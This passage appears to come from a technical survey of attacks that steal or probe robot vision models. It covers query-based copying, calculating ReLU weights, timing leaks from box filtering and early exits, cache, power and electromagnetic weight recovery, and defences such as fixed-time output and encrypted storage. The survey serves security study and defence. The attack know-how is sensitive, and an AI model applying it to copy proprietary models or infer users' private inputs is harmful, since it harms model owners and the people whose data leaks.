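For some small networks, an attacker can calculate weights instead of training a substitute. The method relies on ReLUs, a common type of neuron that outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If you graph the output of a network of such neurons against its input, the graph is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp bends, and each bend marks where one neuron switches on or off.

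Take a network with a single neuron:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 3 · ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 3)

The attacker holds *x*₂ at 0 and slowly raises *x*₁. The answer stays at 0 until *x*₁ reaches 1.5, then rises by 6 for each unit of *x*₁. Just past the bend, raising *x*₂ lowers the answer by 3 per unit. Up to a scale factor, the neuron's sum is therefore 6*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ plus a constant, and the constant must be −9 for the sum to equal 0 at the bend. The result, 6*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 9, is three times the true sum, but a network that outputs ReLU(6*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 9) gives the same answers as the original.

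In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides of the bend, so the attacker has to work out separately on which side the neuron is active. Deeper layers are harder to copy because the attacker can reach them only through earlier ones. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that an inactive neuron in one layer hides the weights attached to it in the next, so the attacker must find several bends that belong to the same deep neuron and combine what each reveals. The paper's attack also defeats a defence that changes how similar the neurons' weights are to make this harder.

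In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer, using raw outputs with about 16 significant digits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) copied small networks so closely that some copies differed from the original by less than one part in ten trillion on all but a billionth of inputs. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), that method worked in practice only on very shallow networks, and the time needed for one step grew exponentially. The 2025 attack was the first complete one whose running time grows much more slowly, as a polynomial.

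By September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) had recovered networks of four and six hidden layers from labels alone, with over 98% agreement on random inputs, though it still needed very many queries. Each layer had 16 neurons, so only 1,280 weights connect the six hidden layers, while the Instagram-trained classifier has 193 million parameters. The test images in this field are also tiny. *Normal Alignment* (2026), for example, shrinks photographs to 8 by 8 pixels. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) adds that limited numerical precision can become a serious obstacle, because the calculations need very accurate measurements of each bend.

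Better algorithms will probably extend these limits, but no efficient attack can work on every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks differ from a simpler one on so few inputs that finding the difference takes an impractical number of queries. These limits don't apply when an attacker can read the weights from the hardware.

### Querying a robot through its camera

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can submit any digital input, which is true for many cloud services but often not for robots. A person who holds printed pictures in front of a robot's camera, one every five seconds, would need about 14 hours for 10,000 queries and 58 days for a million. This is tedious but feasible for building a substitute detector. Recovering exact weights this way seems infeasible, because the method depends on tiny changes to the input that camera noise and shifts in lighting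 would mask.

The robot's owner may be able to feed stored pictures directly to its software instead of showing them to the camera. A subscriber to the message bus who receives both the camera images and the detections gets labelled training data without sending any queries. Saving one frame every ten seconds would yield 10,000 examples in about 28 hours. However, the attacker couldn't choose informative examples, and many would show the same corridor.

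A competitor may also have easier ways to get a comparable model than copying one. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence, notes that anyone with enough data like the victim's can train a comparable model without extraction. Developers have also released the weights of several capable VLAs, including π0.5, and a competitor could adapt these with its own demonstrations. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) argues that copying a large robot policy is unattractive because it requires a wide range of data, queries are limited and charged for, and the copy would probably perform worse. The argument is plausible, but it also helps the paper's case for its watermark, which the paper concedes copying might remove.

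The argument is weaker for a specialised detector in the cloud, such as one that finds faulty welds. A competing factory may have thousands of pictures of welds but no expert to label them, and the service would supply the labels. The narrow task also makes copying easier, since Li and colleagues found that substitutes came closer to the victim when they had to recognise only the most common classes.

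### Detecting the queries

A service can look for customers who seem to be copying its model. Judging queries one at a time is unreliable because some honest queries look suspicious and some attack queries look ordinary, as *D-ADD* points out. The attack queries in *MEAOD*, for example, are mostly normal street scenes. Counting queries doesn't help much with robots, since a robot that sends one frame per second makes 10,000 queries in under three hours of normal work. The order of the frames might be a better sign, because a working robot's frames follow one another smoothly while an attacker's selection jumps from street to street.

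An attacker can respond by spreading queries over many accounts. With 100 accounts, 10,000 queries come to only 100 each. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) is designed to counter this threat. If the model runs on the robot, the manufacturer may not see the queries at all.

Whether a defence works also depends on what the attacker can do. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that, for language models, the same defence can be judged to succeed or fail depending on the number of queries, the number of different inputs and the features of the interface. For example, a detector that catches an attacker sending 10,000 queries from one account may miss one who spreads 100,000 queries across many accounts.

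Li and colleagues suggest disrupting extraction by randomly giving some confident detections a low score, so that the attacker discards them. They acknowledge that this may affect ordinary users. A robot that ignores detections below a certain score, for example, could fail to brake for a pedestrian.

### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognise a model later, so it may provide evidence of copying but doesn't prevent it. Li and colleagues expected watermarks to fail against their attack, because the substitute learns too little about the victim's inner workings. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024) instead puts the mark in the service's answers, altering the boxes returned for some objects so that a substitute trained on them learns the alteration. Honest customers receive the altered boxes too, which matters more for a robot steering around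 an obstacle than for software that sorts photographs.

Watermarks for VLAs have given clear results on the marked models themselves. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the test gave more than 99.8% confidence that a mark was present for marked versions of three VLAs, and less than 0.1% for unmarked ones. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) hides its mark in the random numbers from which a model generates each action, and could still detect it after changes to the actions or the weights. It is easier to recognise a marked model that someone has edited than a new model that has only learned from the marked model's answers.

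The strength of the evidence depends on how often an independently trained model would pass the same test. Suppose an owner has 20 secret test pictures, and a suspect detector gives the marked answer on 12 of them. If independently trained detectors give the marked answer 10% of the time, the chance of one matching on 12 or more pictures is about one in 17 million. If they give it 40% of the time, perhaps because the mark resembles a common mistake, the chance is about one in 18. The owner therefore has to measure this rate on models that are similar to the suspect and known to be independent.

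Close agreement on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of copying, because similar networks that two companies train on the same public collection are also likely to agree most of the time. The owner cannot settle the matter by checking every input either. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks always give the same answers is computationally intractable in general, even with both sets of weights. The owner may not have the suspected copy's weights or even a query interface. If the suspected copy is inside a competitor's robot, the owner may have to show it the secret pictures through the robot's camera.

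## What running time reveals about a model

A manufacturer can stop a detector from returning scores, but anyone who sends it a picture can still measure how long the answer takes. That time would reveal little about the picture if it never varied. In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) note that people often think of a neural network as a series of multiplications and additions that takes roughly the same time on every input.

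That is often true of the network's layers but not of the whole system. Many detectors filter their boxes after the network has finished, some networks stop early when their confidence is high, and models that generate text take longer to produce longer answers. Software can also add timing differences.

*On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines timing leakage as a difference between the distributions of a program's running times for two inputs. An observer who measures the running time can use this difference to learn something about which input the program received. For example, if a model takes 20 to 22 milliseconds to process an empty street and 25 to 28 to process a crowded one, a single measurement is enough to tell them apart. If the ranges overlap, the observer needs several measurements.

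### Guessing a network's depth

Running time differs between models as well as between inputs. A network's layers run one after another, so its running time tends to grow with its depth, the number of layers. In an early study, *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) timed 100 networks on one type of processor and fitted a statistical model that estimates depth from running time. Their best version explained about 86% of the variation in depth.

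They then tested it on three small image classifiers with 9, 11 and 13 layers. The estimates were 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8, which they rounded up to the correct numbers. Ordinary rounding would have given 10 for the 11-layer network. Running time also depends on the size of each layer. In their data, one 16-layer network took 0.86 seconds, while a 19-layer network with fewer weights took 0.55.

Knowing the depth left the attacker fewer designs to search. Duddu and colleagues had a program try 50 designs of the estimated depth and train them on the target's answers. The best copies were 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. However, the attacker needed the same type of processor as the target. The researchers also measured processor time on the machine itself, which excludes network delays and most interference from other programs. The study is now mainly of historical interest,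 because cache use and emissions can reveal individual layers.

### Filtering five boxes by hand

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes a detector's running time depend on what the picture shows. The most common version keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every remaining box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this until every box has been kept or deleted. It measures overlap by dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover.

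Suppose a detector finds two pedestrians and proposes five boxes. All five boxes are 40 pixels wide and have the same height and vertical position.

| Box | Pedestrian | Left edge (pixels) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 100 | 0.95 |
| B | First | 110 | 0.90 |
| C | First | 95 | 0.70 |
| D | Second | 300 | 0.85 |
| E | Second | 305 | 0.65 |

The program keeps A and compares it with the other four boxes. A and B share 30 pixels of width and together cover 50, so their overlap is 0.6. The overlap of A and C is 35/45, or 0.78. If the limit is 0.5, the program deletes both B and C. It then keeps D, compares it with E, finds an overlap of 0.78 and deletes E. Filtering took five comparisons and left one box for each pedestrian.

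Detectors usually discard boxes with low scores before NMS starts. Suppose this detector requires a score of at least 0.6, and poor light lowers all five scores by 0.15. C and E now fall below 0.6, so NMS compares A only with B and D, deletes B, and keeps D. The detector again reports two pedestrians, but NMS has made two comparisons instead of five. More confident detections leave more boxes for NMS to filter, so the running time partly reveals the scores that the manufacturer has hidden.

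The work in NMS grows roughly with the number of objects multiplied by the number of candidate boxes. Each round keeps one box and compares it with those that remain, so there are as many rounds as reported objects. Ten separate objects with ten boxes each take 540 comparisons. Twenty such objects take 2,080, almost four times as many, because doubling the objects also doubles the boxes.

### Timing a real detector

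Biton and colleagues measured this effect in YOLOv3, a widely used detector, with photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The network took the same time however many objects a photograph contained, but NMS took longer when there were more. For pictures cropped to a single object, the rank correlation between the number of candidate boxes and the NMS time was 0.83, where 0 would mean no consistent relationship and 1 would mean that more boxes always took longer.

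An attacker can strengthen the signal by tiling, which means filling a larger picture with copies of the original. In a picture of one object, an extra box adds one comparison. In a 7 by 7 grid, NMS makes 1,225 more comparisons if every copy gains an extra box and the copies don't overlap. The measured correlation rose to 0.86 with a 3 by 3 grid and 0.90 with a 7 by 7 grid. Running time was also strongly related to confidence in a test of only 12 pictures, each repeated 140 times.

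A customer of a cloud service sees only the total time, but can estimate how much of it NMS takes. Biton and colleagues sent the detector black pictures of various sizes. These contain no objects, so NMS takes almost no time and the total is roughly the time the network needs for a picture of that size. If a black picture takes 40 milliseconds and a photograph of the same size takes 55, NMS accounts for about 15. When the researchers repeated the measurements over a network connection, the correlation between the number of boxes and the estimated NMS time was only slightly lower.

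Researchers have shown that timing can help an attacker who sees only a detector's labels to hide an object from it with smaller changes to the picture.

### Using time to test a training set

A detector tends to be more confident about pictures it was trained on, so those pictures should leave more boxes for non-maximum suppression (NMS) to process and take longer. Biton and colleagues used this for dataset inference, which means working out whether a collection of pictures was used in training. They trained YOLO to detect people in 2,000 COCO photographs, then tiled each of those photographs and 2,000 others 5 by 5 and timed the detector on them. The estimated NMS time was 75 seconds or more for 6.8% of the training photographs and 2.9% of the others.

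The running time for one photograph reveals very little about whether the model was trained on it. A time above 75 seconds is about 2.3 times as likely for a training photograph as for other photographs, but few photographs take that long, and a shorter time barely changes the odds. The attacker therefore has to time a collection of photographs and see whether the share above 75 seconds is closer to 6.8%, the rate for training photographs, or 2.9%, the rate for others.

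The halfway point is 4.85%. In a collection of *n* photographs with a true share *p* of slow ones, the observed share varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a 5% error rate, the halfway point must be about 1.645 standard deviations from the true share. For a collection that the developers didn't use, *p* is 0.029, so the attacker needs about 200 photographs to limit false accusations to 5%. Limiting missed training collections to 5% takes about 450 photographs, because the slow share varies more when *p* is 0.068. With 450 photographs, the attacker would expect about 31 slow ones from a training collection and 13 from an unused one, and would accuse the developers if 22 or more were slow.

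These sample sizes are low estimates, because the calculation uses a bell-curve approximation and treats both shares as known exactly. Biton and colleagues calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate that allows for uncertainty in both reference groups. With their formula, a 5% limit would require about 8,000 photographs in each reference group and in the disputed collection. The limit is cautious, so the number actually needed is probably much lower.

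The researchers also chose the 75-second threshold after looking at the timing data that produced the two shares, which may have exaggerated the difference between them. If the true gap were 3 percentage points instead of 3.9, the attacker would need about 1.7 times as many photographs. The researchers calculated the attacker's chance of success from these data and didn't test the attack on new collections.

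### Why a robot would be harder to test

A threshold of 75 seconds is far longer than a working robot allows. A camera that takes 30 frames per second would produce 2,250 frames in that time. Robot software with a deadline for each frame would stop the calculation long before then, and a cloud service might end the request. Someone who owns the robot and can run its detector separately might avoid the deadline.

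Tiling is also difficult through a robot's camera. An attacker could print a grid of copies, but the robot would reduce the grid to the network's usual input size, leaving each copy with few pixels. When Biton and colleagues shrank their tiled pictures in another experiment, the detector missed some of the copies. Without tiling, the attacker would have a weaker signal and would probably need many more pictures.

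The attacker in Biton and colleagues' test also had photographs known to be in the model's training set and others known not to be. A householder who suspects a manufacturer of using her recordings can easily make new ones that the manufacturer has never seen, but she may have no confirmed training images for comparison. They suggest shadow models as a partial substitute, as in ordinary membership tests. The attacker would then have to reproduce both the detector's training and its timing, which would include matching the NMS software and the processor.

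Running time is most useful when the detector's outputs are hidden. A subscriber to a robot's message bus usually receives the scores directly, so running time would add little.

### Networks that stop early

A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached at several depths. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. Suppose the required confidence is 0.9. A clear picture of a pedestrian might reach 0.97 at the first exit, while a dim one scores 0.60 and 0.80 at the first two exits and reaches 0.93 at the third. The dim picture's longer running time shows that the earlier classifiers were less confident.

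Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, found that training images tend to leave these networks at earlier exits than other images, and so finish sooner. In Biton and colleagues' detector, by contrast, training images tended to take longer. For one multi-exit network trained on CIFAR-100, knowing the exit raised the accuracy of a membership test from 68% to 77%.

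Early exits don't necessarily make a model leak more overall. Li and colleagues found that multi-exit networks overfit less than ordinary ones, and so leaked less to tests that used only the scores. On CIFAR-10, such a test was 54% accurate against a multi-exit network, compared with 71% against the ordinary version. An observer who can measure running time recovers some of the lost information.

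Li and colleagues identified the exit from the average of ten timings almost perfectly when each network had a graphics processor to itself. When four networks shared a processor, average accuracy ranged from 71% to almost 100%, depending on the network and the pictures. Network delays also blur the times, but more repetitions can compensate. If σ is the standard deviation of the delay and Δ is the time between two exits, telling their average times apart with 95% confidence takes about

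*N* = 2(1.96σ/Δ)²

measurements of each. For exits 3 milliseconds apart and delays with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, *N* is about 86. This is easy for a customer who can submit the same picture repeatedly, but someone watching a moving robot may see each frame only once.

Some systems split the network between a sensor and a server. The sensor answers easy inputs itself and sends the rest to the server. Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann, in *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks*, describe an attack on these systems in which an observer uses the pattern of encrypted messages to guess the network's answers. Akinsanya and Brennan (2026), in *FedLeaks*, caution that not all networks that adapt their workload to the input are vulnerable, and that an attacker's success depends on the network.

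### Networks built to leak

A dishonest supplier can train a network so that the exit it uses reveals whether a picture has a certain property. In *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a cloud provider supplies the model but can't see its users' pictures or results. The provider trains the network so that, when a picture has the property, confidence is high at one chosen exit and low at the exits before it. It then times each request to infer which exit the network used.

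In one test, the provider used the timing to flag pictures of white men's faces, which made up 14.5% of the pictures. Its flags were right 96% of the time, and it found 79% of the white men's faces. The network's accuracy at its official task did not fall. Across ten properties, the flags were right 79% of the time on average, and the provider found an average of 71% of the pictures with the property.

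On an ordinary graphics processor, one network took 0.41 milliseconds to reach its first exit and 1.96 milliseconds to reach its sixth. Tian and colleagues correctly identified which exit the network used more than 99% of the time, even when it ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator.

Gu, Chen and colleagues, in *An Electromagnetic Covert Channel based on Neural Network Architecture*, built a network that checks for one class at a time and stops at the first match, so its running time reveals the answer. They measured that time from the computer's radio emissions with a cheap receiver and identified every answer correctly in their tests. Both designs are closer to covert channels than to ordinary side channels, because someone deliberately designed the running time to reveal information. They are a reason to check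 the timing of models from outside suppliers, but they don't show how much a robot leaks when nobody has designed it to leak.

### Answers of different lengths

A language model usually writes one token at a time, and each token requires another run through the network. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 10-token answer takes 0.2 seconds and a 40-token answer takes 0.8. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses this relationship to infer sensitive information about a user's input from the response time. The leak comes from generating tokens one by one, so it doesn't depend on a particular processor.

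Running time could also leak information about a robot's surroundings if the robot describes a scene or writes out a plan before moving, since a cluttered room may need a longer description than an empty one, and longer descriptions take more time to generate. A vision-language-action model that always outputs seven action tokens doesn't leak information through output length, although the shape of the input image can affect the running time of some vision-language models.

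### Hiding the running time

The simplest defence is to add a random delay to every answer. An attacker who can repeat a query can average out much of this randomness, so the delays have to be large. Biton and colleagues estimate that they must be about as large as the timing differences they are meant to hide. Duddu and colleagues point out that extra delay is a particular problem for systems that must respond in real time.

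Li and colleagues designed a defence called TimeGuard to stop attackers from averaging out the added delays. It calculates each delay from the picture and a secret key, so the same picture always gets the same delay. In their tests, it removed the advantage attackers gained from knowing the exit while keeping some of the speed of early exits. It would probably protect less against dataset inference, because different pictures get different delays, and an attacker who pools hundreds of pictures can still average those delays out.

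A multi-exit network's exits can also be partly random. Tian and colleagues tested this defense and also simulated adding unnecessary computation. Both weakened their attack, but stronger protection also removed more of the speed gained by exiting early.

With fixed-time output, the software releases every result at the same interval after the frame arrives. If a detector normally takes 15 to 25 milliseconds, that interval could be 30 milliseconds. Timing repeated queries then reveals nothing more, provided the detector always finishes in time. This adds at most 15 milliseconds of delay, during which a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 2 centimetres and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 30 centimetres. A robot that already acts at fixed intervals may not react any later.

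A fixed running time has to cover the slowest picture. Biton and colleagues report that ordinary NMS can take minutes or even hours in the worst case, so a fixed time is impractical without some limit on the work, such as a cap on the number of candidate boxes. With 100 boxes, NMS never needs more than 4,950 comparisons. But 20 pedestrians with five boxes each would reach that cap, and the detector might then drop the low-scoring boxes around someone partly hidden behind a van. Letting the calculation overrun would keep those boxes but reveal that the scene was unusually crowded.

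An attacker may be able to tell which route a network took even when every route takes the same total time. Some processors switch off unused parts to save power, and a part that has been off is slower the next time a program uses it. *GATEBLEED* (2025) tested networks whose early and full routes took essentially the same total time. The attack timed a matrix instruction after each run and identified the route in more than 99% of cases. Fixed-time output therefore protects better against a distant customer than against another program on the robot's own computer.

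A detector without NMS has no filtering time to measure. Biton and colleagues cite detectors that produce their final boxes directly and were already about as accurate as those with NMS. They also suggest faster versions of NMS that process boxes in parallel, which would make the timing differences smaller. They tested only YOLOv3 with ordinary NMS, so the size of the leak in a newer detector has to be measured separately. That measurement should include the software that receives the boxes, because a tracker may still take longer when it has more pedestrians to follow.

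## Recovering architecture and weights from caches, power and electromagnetic emissions

A network's total running time combines the time spent in all its layers. Cache use, power draw and electromagnetic emissions change while the network runs, so an observer can use them to study individual layers and sometimes individual weights.

### What the architecture and the weights are worth

An attacker who knows only a network's architecture avoids some design work but still has to train the weights. The benefit may be small, because good query images mattered more than knowing the victim's architecture in Li and colleagues' experiments with object detectors.

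The architecture is more useful as a step towards the weights, because an attacker has to know which calculation uses each weight before recovering it. An attacker with both has an exact copy of the model and no longer needs to query the original.

Recovering a few weights is far less useful than recovering all of them, since a network with only one correct layer can't detect anything. Fine-tuned models may be an exception, because developers often adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of weights. An attacker who already has the public model needs to recover only those weights, as Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kraken*.

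### Sensing another program's memory use

Programs on the same processor share a cache, which is divided into many small sections called sets. Each memory address belongs to one set. When a set is full, new data replaces old data in it, even if the two belong to different programs.

The prime and probe method uses the competition between programs for space in the cache. The observer's program fills some cache sets with its own data (prime), waits while the other program runs, and then times how long its own data takes to read back (probe). Suppose it watches four sets and the reads take 40, 40, 200 and 40 processor cycles. The third read took longer because the data had to come from the slower main memory, so another program has probably used the third set. The observer learns where in the cache the other program has been active, but can't read that program's data.

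Cache activity can expose the size of a layer because most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. Software usually cuts a large matrix into blocks that fit in the cache and runs the same routine on each block. If a block has 64 columns and the observer sees the routine run five times, the matrix has between 257 and 320 columns. Designers tend to choose round numbers, so 320 is a good guess. The matrix's dimensions depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs in the layer, so a series of these counts gives a rough outline of the network's architecture.

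*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier attack that used the cache of a desktop computer with a four-core Intel Xeon processor. The attack recovered the order of the network's layers and many of their settings, but could not identify others, such as the stride (how far a filter moves between positions in the picture). It also requires the attacker's program to share hardware with the network. Many robots run their networks on a graphics processor (GPU) or a special accelerator, and an attacker monitoring the main processor's cache would probably learn less about those networks. The attacker might still learn about other software, and researchers have used caches to track vehicles.

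Cache observation reveals which memory a program uses but not the numbers stored there, so it generally can't recover weights. Hardware that skips multiplications by zero is a partial exception. The table in *TPUXtract* lists an attack that used memory accesses to identify which weights in an accelerator were zero.

### Recognising layers from their emissions

A trace is one recording of a chip's power draw or electromagnetic field. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues began this line of work on weights and architecture in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), using two microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors found in appliances and simple robots. They opened the chip's package and placed a probe close to the chip.

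A microcontroller does its multiplications one after another, so the researchers could count the neurons in a trace by eye. All 16 neurons were visible in their largest example, a network with hidden layers of six, five and five neurons. The activation functions also had recognisable durations. On the simpler chip, a ReLU took about 6 microseconds and a softmax about 814.

A GPU does many of these steps at once, which hides the individual neurons, but different networks still produce different patterns. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise 15 well-known image networks running on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer used in robots. The classifier identified the right network from a single trace 99% of the time. The test networks had new random weights, so it must have recognised the architectures.

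The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The researchers slowed the GPU to 76 MHz, about a twelfth of its top speed, and used the same board for training and testing. The classifier also chose from a list that included the right answer, so it would misidentify any network that isn't on the list.

Kurian and colleagues' attack on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for running networks on small devices, does not need such a list. The attacker works through the target network one layer at a time. For the first layer, the attacker runs all 5,530 plausible settings on the device and keeps the one whose trace best matches the target's, then does the same for the second layer. Testing two layers in turn takes 11,060 trials, while testing every combination would take about 31 million.

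The attack takes about three hours per layer, so a 28-layer network takes three and a half days, and the largest object detector tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month. Across 18 published models for tasks such as detecting objects and estimating human poses, the attack correctly identified 99.91% of the layer settings. Its errors were small. In one case, it estimated 963 neurons for a layer that had 965.

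That figure leaves out some of the connections between layers. Seventeen of the 18 models contain layers that combine the outputs of two earlier ones, and the trace doesn't directly show where the second output comes from. Kurian and colleagues could identify its source for layers that add the outputs, but only by setting weights in the target to zero, which a real attacker may not be able to do. Their method failed for layers that join outputs end to end, which 13 of the models contain. For the accuracy tests, they assumed the attacker would guess all these connections correctly.

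### Finding a weight by correlation

Correlation analysis is a way to recover a secret number, such as a weight, from many noisy measurements. The attacker tries different values for the weight, predicts the signal each would cause for many known inputs, and looks for the value whose predictions best match the measurements, which should be the correct one.

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight, which is 3, 5 or 7. Storing the result takes slightly more power if its binary form contains more 1s. For an input of 3 and a weight of 5, the result is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the prediction is 4, the number of 1s. The next table shows the predictions for five inputs, with made-up measurements.

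| Known input | Measured signal | Prediction if the weight is 3 | Prediction if it is 5 | Prediction if it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 14.3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 14.6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Correlation with the signal** | | −0.20 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

If *h*ᵢ is the prediction for input *i*, *t*ᵢ is the measurement, and *h̄* and *t̄* are their averages, the correlation is

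ρ = Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*) / √(Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)² · Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²)

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, so the weight is clearly 5. The attacker doesn't need to know the chip's total power use, because adding the same amount to every measurement leaves the correlation unchanged.

Real measurements are much noisier. With *N* traces, a wrong guess typically has a correlation of about 1/√*N* by chance, and the highest correlation among 35,000 wrong guesses is about four times that. If the right guess has a true correlation of only 0.002, it stands out once 4/√*N* falls below 0.002, which takes about 4 million traces. This estimate is rough because a wrong guess close to the right one can also match well.

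A neuron adds many products together, but the chip usually builds up the total in steps. If *s*ⱼ is the total after *j* products, then

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

Once the attacker knows the first weight, the second is the only unknown in the next total, and so on for the remaining weights. For a filter with nine weights and 35,000 possible values for each, this takes 315,000 guesses, compared with about 10⁴¹ if the attacker had to guess all nine together.

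### How much of a model researchers have recovered

Batina and colleagues used correlation analysis to recover weights on their microcontrollers, usually to within 0.01. In one case, the attack gave 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, an error that would hardly affect a network's output. They also reversed the method, using known weights to recover a network's input. A single trace was enough because the chip multiplies each input by many different weights.

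In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from a GPU's emissions. They attacked a version of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, on two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Orin Nano. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and has an identical board to practice on. The table compares these experiments with those on architecture and with *Kraken*, which tested a nearby probe and a more distant antenna.

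| Study | Device and access | Effort | Result | Whole working model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Two microcontrollers, package opened | About 1,000 traces for a weight on the simpler chip, twice as many on the other | Layout of small networks and individual weights | Claimed for small networks, but disputed |
| Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Nano, probe above the chip | One trace, after 15,000 to prepare the classifier | Which of 15 known networks is running | No |
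| *TPUXtract* | Edge TPU, fan and heat sink removed, attacker's own models loaded | About 3 hours per layer | 99.91% of layer settings | No |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, heat sink removed | 10 days, up to 20 million traces | 9,564 parameters from two layers | No |
| *BarraCUDA* | Orin Nano, heat sink removed | 1 day, up to 3 million traces | 316 parameters from one layer | No |
| *Kraken*, nearby | Orin Nano, probe at the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 traces for an average weight | All 288 weights in the first of two layers | No |
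| *Kraken*, at a distance | RTX 4090 desktop GPU, antenna 1 metre away behind glass | 2 million traces | One of three target weights | No |

The dispute in the first row is about how complete the recovery was. Batina and colleagues conclude that their methods can recover all the sensitive parameters of a small network. Kurian and colleagues say the attack didn't recover the biases (the constants added to each neuron's sum) and failed to recover weights on the 32-bit microcontroller. The 2018 paper does show recovery on that chip, but of only one weight.

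In *BarraCUDA*, the analysis after the measurements took about six minutes for each 16-bit weight. At that rate, copying all of EfficientNet-B0's roughly 5.3 million parameters would take 60 years on one machine, or about three weeks on a thousand. Horvath and colleagues say copying a full model was beyond their means but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. The estimate assumes that weights deep in the network are as easy to recover as those in the first two layers.

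Storing weights in fewer bits doesn't necessarily make the attack easier. The Orin Nano stored its weights as 8-bit integers, so each had only 256 possible values. But its GPU sums as many as four products before storing the result, so from the second layer on, the attacker would have to guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Inputs that set three of the four products to zero would avoid this problem, but Horvath and colleagues did not show that an attacker can produce such inputs deep inside a network. Doing so would be harder still for someone who can only show pictures to a robot's camera.

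*Kraken* improves the predictions by using the combined signal from multiplications that happen at the same time. In this case, the GPU multiplies the same weight by 16 parts of a picture at once. If the attacker predicts the signal from only one of these products, the other 15 act as noise. The attacker can also combine signals from different moments when the chip uses the same weight. In one example that combined three such moments, the correct value ranked first after only about 10,000 traces.

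The size of this improvement is unclear. *Kraken* gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and compares this with the millions that the earlier attack needed. However, *BarraCUDA* also reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because they used different clock speeds and different parts of the GPU. The attack in *Kraken* also depended on chosen inputs with zeros in the right places.

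The test from a metre away used a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a powerful desktop card. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights next to each target weight. In three tests, the target's correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. They describe the attack as not yet practical, so a passing stranger with an antenna is not currently a realistic threat to a robot's weights. The same antenna, 25 centimetres from the chip, could easily show how many tokens the model had generated, which requires much less detail.

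### Reading the model file

Someone who has the robot might not need any of these methods. If the model is an ordinary file on an unprotected memory card, they can copy it and get every weight exactly, so they would have no reason to spend ten days measuring emissions to recover 9,564 parameters.

Side channels become important when the manufacturer has blocked this route, which usually takes several protections together:

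- **Encrypted storage** makes a copied file useless without the key.
- **Secure boot** lets the robot start only software that the manufacturer has signed, so the owner can't load a modified system that saves the file after decryption.
- **Protected memory** keeps the decrypted weights away from other programs, and in some designs also encrypts them in the memory chips.

Leaving out one protection can make the others ineffective. *TPUXtract* lists a cold boot attack that recovered weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator that plugs into a USB port. Such attacks restart a device and read what remains in its memory. On a microcontroller, the manufacturer also has to block the debugging connection. Batina and colleagues give a blocked connection as a reason why an attacker might turn to side channels.

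Even when these protections work, the chip still has to calculate with the real weights, and its emissions depend on them. Kurian and colleagues list an attack that recovered the weights of a network's first two layers from an AMD-Xilinx accelerator, even though the manufacturer had encrypted the accelerator's internal design.

A locked device makes some side-channel attacks harder. The attacker in *TPUXtract* has to load thousands of small test models onto the device, which secure boot could prevent if it also covers model files. An attacker might use a development board with the same chip instead, but its traces might match the target device's less well. Correlation analysis requires the attacker to know the exact inputs to the network, so encrypting the link from the camera would help too.

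It isn't known how often robots ship without these protections. None of these extraction studies surveyed commercial products, so they don't establish whether most attackers would need a side channel. Batina and colleagues knew of no public neural network software in 2018 that included side-channel protection, but that observation didn't cover encryption of model files. When Horvath and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, the company recommended following its guidelines on preventing physical access, which a manufacturer can't do for a robot it has sold.

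### Shuffling and masking

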